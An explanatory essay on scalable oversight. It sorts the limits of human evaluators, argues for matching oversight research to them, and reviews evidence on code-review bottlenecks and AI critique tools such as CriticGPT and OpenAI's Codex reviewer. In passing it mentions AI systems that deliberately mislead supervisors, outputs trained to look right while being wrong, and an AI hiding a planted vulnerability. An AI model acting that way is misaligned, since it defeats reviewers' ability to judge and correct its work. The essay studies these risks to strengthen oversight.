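# Matching AI oversight research to the limits of human evaluators in coding, science and strategic advice

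## What limits a human evaluator, and the argument for matching research to those limits

Developers of AI systems depend on people to judge what those systems produce, both in training and in use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant, people compare pairs of answers. The developer trains a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and the assistant then learns to write answers that score well with that model. In use, a programmer might read AI-written code before adding it to a product. Regulators also rely on human judgment. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, observes that the human-oversight rule in Article 14 of the EU AI Act assumes reviewers can scrutinise what they approve, however much of it there is. The person who does this judging, alone or with tools, is the *evaluator*.

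People now do only a small part of the judging directly, mainly because of cost. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that checking every AI action would be too expensive, even with good techniques for deciding whether a single action is acceptable. Developers therefore hand most of the checking to cheaper AI judges, which are less accurate and usually weaker than the system they oversee. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI agents' work each week, and staff read about 50 of them, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). But people still decide whether to release a model or start a costly training run, and the AI judges take their standard of good work from people, so a mistake in human judgement can have far-reaching effects.

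### Scalable oversight

Researchers call this problem *scalable oversight*, and they have used the term for two different difficulties. In the first, a person can judge the work well, but doing so takes too long to repeat often. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a robot that cleans offices, where the real objective is how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so the trainer uses a quicker measure, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can score well by sweeping the mess under the rug. One remedy the paper suggests is to let the robot see its true reward on a small share of its attempts (10% in the simplest experiment it proposes) and learn which easily observed signals predict that reward.

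In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) addressed a different problem, which was how to supervise "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". They had in mind models that know things their supervisors don't, or that deliberately mislead them, and a few more hours of checking will not solve that problem.

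The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both difficulties, cost and complexity. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. They found that reviewers of leading open-source AI projects wrote fewer comments per line of code as the amount of code grew. This is some evidence for the claim about volume, but the claim that the problem will come long before the other is a forecast. A definition that covers both difficulties would be "methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably or affordably judge unaided".

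### Four limits on an evaluator

An *evaluator limit* is a specific reason why someone's judgement stops reflecting the quality of the output. The easiest way to tell limits apart is to ask what would fix the judgement.

- **Time.** The same person, knowing only what she knows now, would reach the right verdict if she had more hours.
- **Expertise.** More hours would not help her, but a specialist looking at the same evidence would get it right.
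- **Missing outcomes.** Even a specialist with ample hours cannot tell, because the event that would settle the matter lies far off or will never happen.
- **Openness to persuasion.** Her verdict moves with the way the output presents itself while its quality stays the same.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes limits of time from limits of expertise in much the same way. It classes mistakes that come from limited time, attention or care as tractable, and separates them from tasks that people judge badly "even given perfect information and extended time". It also notes that an evaluator could sometimes find out what she needs through extensive research, but in practice never will. A programmer could become a biochemist given ten years, so the repair test for time has to count only the hours that the job could conceivably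 allow, perhaps a few days.

Bowman and colleagues happened to create each of these two limits separately. One group of participants answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, many of which need specialised knowledge. A second group answered questions about short stories of around 5,000 words. Any fluent reader can answer those after reading the story, which takes 15 to 30 minutes, but the participants had only five. On their own, four of the five people in the first group scored 57%, and four of the five in the second scored 49%. Nobody could tell from the scores alone which group lacked knowledge and which lacked time.

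The lack of observed outcomes is a separate problem because it affects experts too. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves. Despite their training and decades to think, they gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Science tends to recover from bad individual judgement because results correct it, more dependably in physics than in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. An evaluator who has no results to check against lacks that correction.

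Evaluators can also lack results because waiting for them is dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Testing a new drug on a patient is very informative, but the patient may be dead by the time the evaluator learns that the drug failed. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the results may not carry over to the patient.

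Persuasion can mislead evaluators in any domain. Bowkis and colleagues trace it to training. When developers train a system on human approval, they reward it for looking right, and where people judge badly, an answer can look right and be wrong. The mistakes that survive are then concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. This can happen without any intent to deceive, and the paper expressly sets deliberate sabotage aside. Other limits make the problem worse. For example, a tired reviewer relies more on the summary at the top. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated approval requests reduce scrutiny until approval becomes automatic.

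### When a limit binds

An evaluator may face several limits at once. A limit is *binding* when it currently determines how good the evaluation is, so that relaxing any other would change little. Let q(h, k, r, p) be the probability that a verdict is correct, where h is the evaluator's hours, k her specialist knowledge, r how much of the eventual result she can see, and p her protection against persuasive presentation. Time binds if a feasible increase in h raises q noticeably and feasible increases in k, r and p hardly change it. Binding is defined the same way for the other three limits.

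A production line runs only as fast as its slowest stage, and Pistillo and colleagues apply the same idea to the speed of AI research. They cite Anthropic's report that sessions with its Claude models spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. At that figure, even an infinitely fast model would shorten a session by only a fifth. Quality of judgement is limited in a similar way, but removing one limit can expose another. A reviewer with unlimited time may next be held back by her ignorance of the subject. Limits also depend on the person and the task. In the short-story experiment, the fifth participant, whom Bowman and colleagues left out of their results as an outlier, scored 89% unaided under the same five-minute limit that held the other four to 49%. Sometimes no single limit binds, because the evaluator needs both more time and more knowledge before either helps.

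### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, proposed in 2024 that tasks lie on a spectrum from *crisp* to *fuzzy*. According to Bowkis and colleagues, crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, have clear success criteria on which experts reliably agree. Fuzzy tasks, such as judging what a research paper implies, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them.

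Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Almost everyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, though almost no one could write down exact criteria for it. Bowkis and colleagues therefore further divide fuzzy tasks by how well people can supervise them. The paper counts much ordinary writing among the easy ones. It defines the hard ones as "tasks without clear evaluation criteria, for which human judgement is systematically flawed", and its main example is judging research. If evaluators made random errors, asking more of them would help, but averaging doesn't remove a bias they all share, and a system trained on their judgements will learn it. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) reports that Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 directing its scalable-oversight research at hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress, although he adds that people can still read and understand what current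 models produce.

Even in coding, usually treated as the model crisp domain because programmers can run tests, tests don't cover everything an evaluator needs to judge. METR, which measures AI capabilities, had people examine 15 *pull requests* (proposed code changes submitted for review) from AI agents. According to its *Research Update* (2025), none was fit to merge as it stood, and even those that passed the human-written tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair on average. Agents have improved a great deal since, but the later benchmark *sudo L7* (2026) also requires more than working code. An attempt at any of its 60 tasks passes only if it meets all of that task's essential criteria, and 203 of the 374 essential criteria across the set carry no label for functional correctness. Many of these concern things like truthful reporting and communication. They aren't quite fuzzy, since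 experts may well agree on whether a report is truthful, but somebody has to read the report to judge it.

A task's place on this spectrum therefore doesn't determine which limit its evaluator will meet, since reviewing a thousand patches can exhaust her even when each one is clearly right or wrong.

### Three tasks and the limits they meet

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges its customers twice. An AI system finds that the shop's software resends a payment request whenever the network times out, and submits a pull request that makes the server ignore duplicates. An experienced engineer could reproduce the fault, read the patch, run the tests and reach a sound verdict in an afternoon, but she has thirty other AI-written pull requests waiting, so the first limit she meets is time. *Review capacity* is how much AI output the available people can check to a given standard in a given time.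 *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that it does not grow just because agents can produce more patches.

Now suppose the system proposes that a mutation far from an enzyme's active site disables the enzyme by changing its shape. Giving the engineer a week to evaluate this claim would do little to improve her verdict, but a structural biologist might notice within an hour that the proposed change contradicts what is known about the enzyme's structure. The main limit here is the evaluator's expertise. The lack of a known outcome is a close second, because the experiment that would settle the question could take months.

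Finally, a maker of kitchen equipment asks whether to enter the Brazilian market, and the system writes a memo advising it to enter next year with a local partner. The directors have weeks to decide and can hire experts on Brazil, but the experts disagree, and nothing in the memo can show which of them is right. Three years later, the venture has made or lost money, partly because of the exchange rate and a rival's bankruptcy, and nobody can see what would have happened if the company had stayed out of Brazil. Griffin notes that people can sometimes measure fuzzy work by its effect on something countable, such as profit. Here, the profit figure will come too late to help the directors judge the memo, and too many other causes will have affected it.

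Persuasive writing can distort any of these judgments, such as when a patch comes with a confident description or an enzyme with an elegant explanation. Not every task in a domain has the same limits as the example given for it. If a payment fault shows up only in the annual accounts, the engineer has to wait for them to see whether the code worked. A biologist can sometimes run a quick laboratory test instead of assessing a long argument.

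### The matching argument

From cases like these one can build an argument about which oversight research to do when. It has four premises.

1. Evaluators in different domains run into different limits.
2. Researchers can forecast the order in which those limits begin to bind: time in coding, then expertise in science, then missing outcomes in strategic advice.
3. Each limit has methods that relieve it.
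4. The limit that binds earliest deserves the most urgent research.

The pairing of domains, limits and methods combines ideas from several authors, none of whom is responsible for the whole.

Under this argument, oversight of coding should use *critique models*, which are AI models that point out specific errors in another model's output. Oversight of science should use *expert-assisted protocols* and *debate*. Expert-assisted protocols combine scarce or partial specialist judgement with AI help to evaluate work that no single evaluator can judge alone. In debate, AI systems argue opposing sides and a less capable judge decides. Oversight of strategic advice should use *outcome prediction* and *process supervision*. Outcome prediction trains or judges a system by forecasts that someone later scores against what happened. Process supervision rewards the steps that led to an answer or plan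 instead of its result.

The premise that evaluators' limits differ by domain is the easiest to accept, at least for typical cases. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes an agent that acts faster than a person can review from one that works outside the reviewer's expertise, but it does not link either case to a domain. The forecast of an order needs further support, which researchers dispute.

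Whether each method relieves its own limit is an empirical question, and early experiments do not show such a neat match. When Bowman and colleagues let participants consult an unreliable AI assistant by chat, accuracy rose by up to 36 percentage points over people working alone, and the human–AI teams beat the assistant alone by about 10 points on both tasks. The same crude method thus helped both people who lacked knowledge and people who lacked time. This is thin evidence, with four participants per task and 100 questions each, but it counts against the idea that every limit needs its own tool. Nor does adding assistance guarantee better results. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which human–AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone.

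The pairing looks weakest for process supervision. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* finds that the evidence in its favour comes mainly from mathematical reasoning and code, where someone can check the individual steps. The steps of a market-entry plan are much harder to check than the lines of a proof. The paper also considers any ranking of the oversight methods for working agents premature. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such scalable-oversight protocols in production.

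The premise about urgency differs from the others because it sets a priority, which a forecast alone cannot establish. It has some merit, since a limit that binds today is already letting errors through, and researchers can try their tools on real work. But methods differ in *lead time*, the time it takes to develop a version reliable enough to use. If a tool for checking code takes one year to build and a trustworthy way of judging advice takes ten, someone could agree that code review will fail first and still start with strategic advice.

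## Time as the limit in coding: when review cannot keep pace with output

The argument for matching oversight research to evaluators' limits begins with coding because programmers already receive more AI output than they can read. An engineer with thirty AI-written pull requests in her queue could review any one of them properly, but she doesn't have time to review all thirty that way.

### Oversight as a question of cost

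Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, made this point more generally in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024). He described an AI that takes a great many actions, any one of which a person would eventually understand, but only after more hours than anybody can pay for. Oversight methods are then valuable because they improve the judgement people can reach in each hour. He thought this situation was more central than the one people mostly picture when they discuss scalable oversight, in which a very powerful AI's actions have subtle properties that no human could grasp.

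A developer with H hours of human attention and N actions to check has H/N hours for each action, which determines how subtle a problem the checkers can find. Suppose a specialist needs two days to find a well-hidden vulnerability in a patch. The developer can spend two days reviewing one patch but not every patch, so the vulnerability will probably get through.

Shlegeris accepted that the distinction between an unaffordable check and an impossible one stops mattering when an action is so subtle that checking it would cost more than the whole AI project. But he expected much of the risk to come from the first AI systems able to transform society, which may not be much smarter than people. Spending the project's entire budget on checking one of their dangerous actions would very plausibly expose it, while the ordinary budget per action might not.

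The time available to evaluate each action isn't fixed. If larger models learn more from each human judgement, developers could collect far fewer judgements in training and spend much more time on each. Shlegeris wanted researchers to study that trade-off. It helps less once the system is in use, because a software team can't reduce the number of reviews by sampling when every pull request needs a decision.

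He also distinguished *throughput*, the number of judgements of a given quality that a fixed budget buys, from *latency*, the delay before each judgement arrives. A team that reviews everything on Fridays may have ample throughput but poor latency, since an agent that finishes on Monday waits four days for an answer. Slow answers leave agents idle and make training less effective when a model learns from feedback while it works.

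### What happens when too much work arrives

Suppose a team can spend 40 hours a week on review, and a careful review takes an hour. The team kept up when it received 36 pull requests a week, but after it adopts coding agents, it receives 80. Suppose also that one pull request in twenty contains a serious fault, and that a one-hour review catches 80% of these faults but a half-hour review catches only 60%. The team has four simple ways to respond.

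| Response | Pull requests waiting after ten weeks | Serious faults merged per week |
|---|---|---|
| Review each for an hour and let the rest wait | 400 | 0.4 |
| Give each one half an hour | 0 | 1.6 |
| Review 40 for an hour and merge 40 unread | 0 | 2.4 |
| Accept only 40 and turn the others away | 0 | 0.4 |

If the team keeps its standard, the backlog grows by 40 a week, and after ten weeks a new pull request waits ten weeks for review. To avoid a backlog, the team has to review less thoroughly or leave some changes unreviewed. The numbers are invented, but any team whose inflow exceeds its review capacity faces the same choice. The programmer Armin Ronacher describes an open-source project, Pi, that leaves some changes unreviewed by automatically closing pull requests from people who aren't already trusted.

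### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of this pressure on review time. It studies a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

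Developers took up AI tools in different months, so the researchers used a staggered difference-in-differences design. They compared each developer's output before and after adoption, then subtracted the change over the same period among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Early adopters were already much more productive than everyone else, so simply comparing the two groups would have overstated the tools' effect. The estimate could still be wrong if some developers changed other habits in the same month they adopted AI.

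Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. He and colleagues attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to AI in their preferred estimate, which removes anything that affected the whole company in a given month. Their figures on review have a weaker basis because they are before-and-after trends for one organisation, and the researchers present them as descriptive.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of people reviewing grew 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which added to the reading. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

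Less of the remaining human review included written comments. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without any comment stayed at around half. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Approving without comment doesn't prove carelessness, because a reviewer may read a clean patch closely and have nothing to add, particularly if an AI reviewer has already pointed out the obvious faults.

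The company went through two of the responses in the table, starting with longer waiting times. By the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took 66 hours or more from first commit (the first saved change) to merge. That figure then fell in early 2026 because the company sent fewer changes through careful human review, not because people were reviewing faster. Among pull requests that got a written human comment, the corresponding figure peaked near 114 hours and remained around 73, compared with about 63 before the surge.

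One result is evidence against the idea that people approve AI-written code with little scrutiny. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge.

### Evidence from other firms and developers

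This company had unlimited AI budgets and a public target that counted merged pull requests, so it may have been unusually willing to accept weaker review. The August version of Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026) covers 718 firms and 300 million recorded events, including code changes, project tasks and calendar entries. Chen and Stratton too relied on differences in when firms adopted the tools. AI agents made coding more productive, but the gain did not fully turn into finished software, a shortfall they attribute to code review. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and led to revisions more often.

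Reported sizes for these effects differ because the researchers have kept extending and revising their data. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume by 30%, but not software releases* uses data up to March 2026 and reports that pull requests rose 23% and the time to merge them rose 49%. A November revision covers 655 firms up to August 2026. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that, in this revision, pull requests rose 35.7% and time to approval rose 56.1%.

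Woodruff, who writes about software design, had claimed a few days earlier that most teams respond to the extra code by rubber-stamping it. He withdrew the claim after reading the revision, which estimated that firms cut the labour they spent on coding by 22.7% and raised the labour they spent on review by 43.4%, with no significant change in bug reports per developer. He still cautioned that firms that pay for an analytics service to monitor their engineering are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug reports do not measure outages in live software, on which the paper has no data. Taken with the single-company study, the revision's estimates suggest that a shortage of review time can lead to either delay or shallower review, and that managers have considerable influence over which occurs.

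*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied the bottleneck by measuring output. It followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, commits rose by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and software releases by only 30%.

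They summarise this shrinkage as an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the two are like left and right shoes, where extra left shoes are useless, and at very high values they are interchangeable. The standard formula for a single stage of production, with both inputs given equal weight for simplicity, is

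Y = (½X^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where the elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ).

Y is output, X is the AI-written material coming in and H is human effort. An elasticity of 0.25 means ρ = −3. If X = H = 1, then Y = 1. Doubling X while holding H fixed raises Y to about 1.21, and making X infinite raises it only to about 1.26. Once there is plenty of code, nearly all further progress has to come from human effort.

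This is good evidence that something after code is written limits output, but weaker evidence that the limit is review. Demirer and colleagues inferred the elasticity by fitting a model in which human effort complements AI output, and that effort includes deciding what to build and when to release it as well as checking code. Demand may matter too. New apps had become more common, to varying degrees, in the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of newly launched apps had not risen in any of them.

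### Review in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues studied the publicly visible part of the code that matters most directly to AI safety. Their sample covers 224 organisations with public AI projects, and between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. They compared early 2024, before their methods could detect any AI-written pull requests, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026. The median regular contributor was submitting 183% more code by the end.

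People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no detected AI use, the same share as in early 2024. For those with detected AI use, the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but that gap disappears when each contributor counts equally. The pooled figure gives more weight to people who submit more pull requests, so the gap seems to come from a minority of prolific contributors rather than from AI-written code itself. This fits a shortage of reviewers' time quite well, since the people who produce the most are the hardest to keep up with. Among 42 accounts that used automation to submit at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

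The drop in comments is larger and harder to interpret. By June 2026 reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had written on pull requests in early 2024, and 46% as many on other pull requests. Bodkin and colleagues read this as a sign of reduced attention, which it may be, but the rate can also fall because pull requests get longer. If a reviewer writes three comments on each pull request whatever its length, and pull requests double in length, her rate halves. The comparison between AI-assisted and other pull requests is also less clear than it looks, because the 17% detected as AI-assisted is a minimum and some of the others contain AI-written code.

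### Whether reviewers' judgement has become worse

A long review queue is a failure of throughput or latency. It becomes a failure of judgement only if reviewers start approving work they would have rejected with more time, or rejecting work they would have approved. A team with a backlog of 400 pull requests may still judge every one it reviews correctly.

Several results count against the idea that judgement has already collapsed. At the company He and colleagues studied, review became much thinner, yet the share of pull requests that were *reverts* (changes that undo an earlier change) fell slightly. Developers who submitted AI-written pull requests were also no more likely than those who submitted other code to follow up with a bug fix rather than a new feature. If careful human review had been stopping many obvious failures, removing so much of it should have led to more reverts. The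 steady number of bug reports in Chen and Stratton's revision supports the same conclusion, although the firms they studied mostly kept reviewing.

A flat revert rate can mean that code quality held steady, or that quality and attention fell together. The share of merged pull requests that a team reverts because of defects is d × n × u, where d is the share with a serious defect, n is the chance that someone notices the defect and traces it to that pull request, and u is the chance that the team then reverts the pull request instead of patching it. If d is 4% and n and u are both one half, the team reverts 1% of its pull requests. Now suppose d doubles to 8% while n falls to one quarter because people read less of the code. The team still reverts 1%.

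Suppose the AI fixes the online shop's occasional double charges with a patch that drops any second payment of the same amount from the same customer within an hour. The double charges stop and the tests pass, but a customer who deliberately buys two identical gift cards in separate orders now gets the second one free. She is unlikely to complain, and the loss appears months later as a small discrepancy in the accounts. An engineer who finds it will probably write a better rule rather than revert a patch that other code now depends on, so the mistake won't be counted in the revert rate.

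Reverts are a poor guide to security for a similar reason. A vulnerability causes no trouble until somebody exploits it, and an AI that planted one on purpose would try to hide it. Code that works but is hard to change won't prompt a revert either. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability, and that a growing volume of pull requests lowers the share that are reverts. They also found that with AI use, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold and new features 2.1-fold, but they couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new AI-written ones.

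Many companies don't collect the figures that would help. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, surveyed 377 software specialists in the United States and Europe, and only 22% said their companies track defects found after release, according to Inc. Russia.

A direct test would be fairly simple, if expensive. A company could take a random sample of the pull requests it merged under pressure, give the same reviewers a full day for each, and count how often they changed their minds. It could also plant known faults and see how many of them reviewers catch in ten minutes, an hour and a day. In 2024, Shlegeris called for research on how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources spent on it, and suggested starting with auditing code for backdoors. Unlike studies of queues, comments and releases, such tests would show whether time is the binding limit, because they would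 measure how much reviewers' accuracy improves when only their time increases.

### When more time would no longer help

Time is the limit in coding only if reviewers would understand the code given longer to read it, and that may become less true. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI understood the library's concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. On average, they also did not finish significantly faster. The experiments studied people learning something new, so they don't show that experienced engineers lose their understanding of systems they built themselves. But people who are learning now are supposed to become reviewers later, and if they never acquire that understanding, more time won't make up for it.

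Review capacity also depends on how many people know the code. Woodruff notes that the reviewers in Chen and Stratton's data were overwhelmingly people who already knew the code. A company that hires ten engineers therefore doesn't gain ten engineers' worth of review capacity, at least until they have learned the system. If AI now writes most of the new parts and nobody studies them, fewer people may be able to review those parts even as the company grows. The apparent shortage of time would then be a shortage of expertise, in the domain where expertise should be plentiful under the matching argument.

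Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits* to catch this early at companies that develop advanced AI. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and call in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, those people explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it fails, without using AI to produce their answers. At least one person must be able to answer for each important aspect. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since no one in the industry fully can. If the group fails, the developer pauses further work on that piece and any release that depends on it until the group has filled the gaps in its understanding.

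The audits save time by examining a few pieces of work thoroughly. If a fraction f of the work would fail an audit, and auditors pick n pieces at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n. When a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure. When only one piece in twenty would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. The method is therefore suited to detecting a general loss of understanding, but would easily miss a single badly understood change. It also relies on expert auditors who have spent long enough inside the company to know its systems, and such people are scarce. A team could also pass by explaining fluently how its code works while overlooking the same fault that its reviewers missed. No AI developer has yet tried the method.

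## AI critique and review tools for code

Audits examine only a few pieces of work thoroughly, so most pull requests still need another reviewer. Companies increasingly use another AI for this. In the matching argument, critique models are the remedy for a shortage of time, because an engineer with thirty pull requests waiting would no longer have to search each one for faults herself. This works only if she can check the model's criticisms faster than she could have found the faults, and can trust it at least somewhat when it finds none.

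### Training a model to criticise

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained models to critique summaries of short texts, rather than code, by imitating critiques that people had written. Labellers who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than labellers working alone. They also found the intended flaw 50% more often in summaries written to mislead.

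The same model also learned to detect whether a summary contained any flaw, which let Saunders and colleagues compare the flaws it could detect with those it could explain. They found no clear sign that this gap narrowed as models grew, and concluded that even large models may detect problems that they don't state in their critiques. This makes an evaluator's work harder, because a warning that doesn't identify the problem gives her nothing specific to check.

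In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method also used to train ChatGPT, and added a step at the beginning.

1. **Insert a bug.** A contractor edits code written by ChatGPT so that it contains a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if she had caught it in review. She also tries an existing critic on the code, and is supposed to keep only bugs that it misses in at least one of three attempts.
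2. **Rank critiques.** The same contractor compares three model-written critiques with her own description. She rates whether each one catches the bug, leaves out other serious problems, or includes invented problems and trivial complaints, and she gives each an overall score.
3. **Train a reward model.** A second model learns to predict the overall rankings.
4. **Train the critic.** Reinforcement learning adjusts the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.
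5. **Search.** When someone uses the critic, it generates 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code, and a scoring rule picks one.

The inserted bug makes the critiques much easier to rank. A contractor may not know which of four critiques of unfamiliar code is right, but she knows about the bug she planted. Critics trained only on unmodified code did much worse, probably because contractors agreed less often about which critique was better.

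The last step scores each critique as r + λn, where r is the reward model's score, n is the number of passages the critique flags as problems, and λ is a bonus for each one. Suppose one critique has r = 2.0 and flags three passages, while another has r = 1.6 and flags six. The first ranks higher when λ is 0.1, with 2.3 against 2.2, but the second ranks higher when λ is 0.2, with 2.8 against 2.6. A higher bonus therefore produces longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more that don't exist. McAleese and colleagues could choose any point along this trade-off but didn't know which was best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have meant repeating the whole training process at each point.

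### How CriticGPT compared with people

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and spent about fifty minutes on each example. When they edited CriticGPT's critiques, the results were more comprehensive than critiques by people working alone. The edited critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's originals, but they contained fewer invented problems because contractors often deleted bad comments, though critiques by people working alone contained the fewest.

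OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reports that a second contractor preferred critiques written by a person working with CriticGPT to those of an unassisted person more than 60% of the time. Another widely repeated figure, 63%, is less certain because the paper and the announcement describe it differently. The paper's abstract says contractors preferred model critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on naturally occurring errors, whereas the announcement says they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases.

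The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that it substantially lowered the rating. A second rater without a critique marked answers rated flawless down that far only 6% of the time. The two percentages aren't fully comparable, because the first covers only answers the critic had flagged, but they suggest the critic could direct people to mistakes they had missed.

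These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The code samples were short, single files with no repository to search, and the bugs could usually be traced to one place. McAleese and colleagues also didn't test whether better critiques led to a better ChatGPT.

The paper attributes the contractors' worse performance mainly to their shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. Their fifty minutes for a short piece of code was more than most reviewers get. The critic seems to have supplied thoroughness and some specialist knowledge, so its success isn't clear evidence that critique relieves a shortage of time.

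### OpenAI's reviewer for working programmers

By late 2025 OpenAI had built a reviewer into Codex, its coding agent, and was using it on every pull request in its internal repositories. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) explains that CriticGPT had influenced the design but wasn't suitable for everyday use. The new reviewer can search the whole repository and run the code, whereas earlier tools were typically given only the *diff*, the lines a pull request adds or removes. In OpenAI's tests, these abilities helped a GPT-5 model catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms, and training it specifically for review improved it further.

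The designers also preferred *precision*, the share of comments that are right, to *recall*, the share of real faults that the tool finds, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time, and comments that nobody reads don't help catch faults. During training, where no human has to read the comments, OpenAI favors recall and accepts automated checks that raise too many false alarms.

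The team states its rule for a worthwhile comment as a formula. If p is the probability that the comment is correct, S the cost it saves when correct, V the cost of checking it and F the damage done by a false alarm, then the comment's expected value is

pS − V − (1 − p)F.

Suppose fixing a bug now saves two hours of work later, checking an AI review tool's comment takes 15 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 30 minutes because the author changes code that was fine. A comment with an 80% chance of being correct saves an average of 96 − 15 − 6 = 75 minutes. At 20%, the average is 24 − 15 − 24 = −15 minutes, so the tool should not post the comment. The break-even probability is 30%.

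The answer depends heavily on how long checking takes, and it can take surprisingly long. In a 2025 talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Maja Trębacz described comments on her own code that she at first thought were wrong. She discovered that the reviewer was right only after an hour of investigation. If checking takes an hour in the example above, the break-even probability doubles to 60%.

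The value of a comment also depends on how much time catching the bug would save. If finding a security hole would save 100 hours, a comment with only a 5% chance of being right saves about 257 minutes on average, assuming the same time lost to checking and false alarms. So the rule doesn't always favour precision. A tool tuned to keep programmers happy with its ordinary comments could suppress the tentative warnings that matter most for safety, unless its instructions treat rare, severe faults differently. OpenAI lets teams adjust the reviewer's instructions for each repository.

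Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. Trębacz and colleagues report that this rate was 46% for pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53% for human-written ones. They consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. The gap might mean that the reviewer is a little less accurate on AI-written code, or that people care less about improving code they didn't write.

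The difference between Codex-written and human-written code was clearer when the researchers limited how much computation the reviewer could use. They measured how many faults the reviewer found from a set that an earlier AI reviewer had identified and people had confirmed. With a small computation budget it still found a large share, which they take as evidence that checking code can require less computation than writing it. But as the budget shrank, that share fell faster on Codex-written code than on human-written code. A company that limits computation for automated review may therefore lose the most protection on AI-written code, the kind that is growing fastest.

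### What outside researchers found

OpenAI reported these figures for its own product, and outside researchers have reported less favourable results for AI reviewers generally. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) cites a large-scale analysis in which programmers acted on 60% of human review comments but only 0.9% to 19.2% of those from AI agents. OpenAI's higher figure could come from its emphasis on precision, its staff's familiarity with the tool, or a stronger model.

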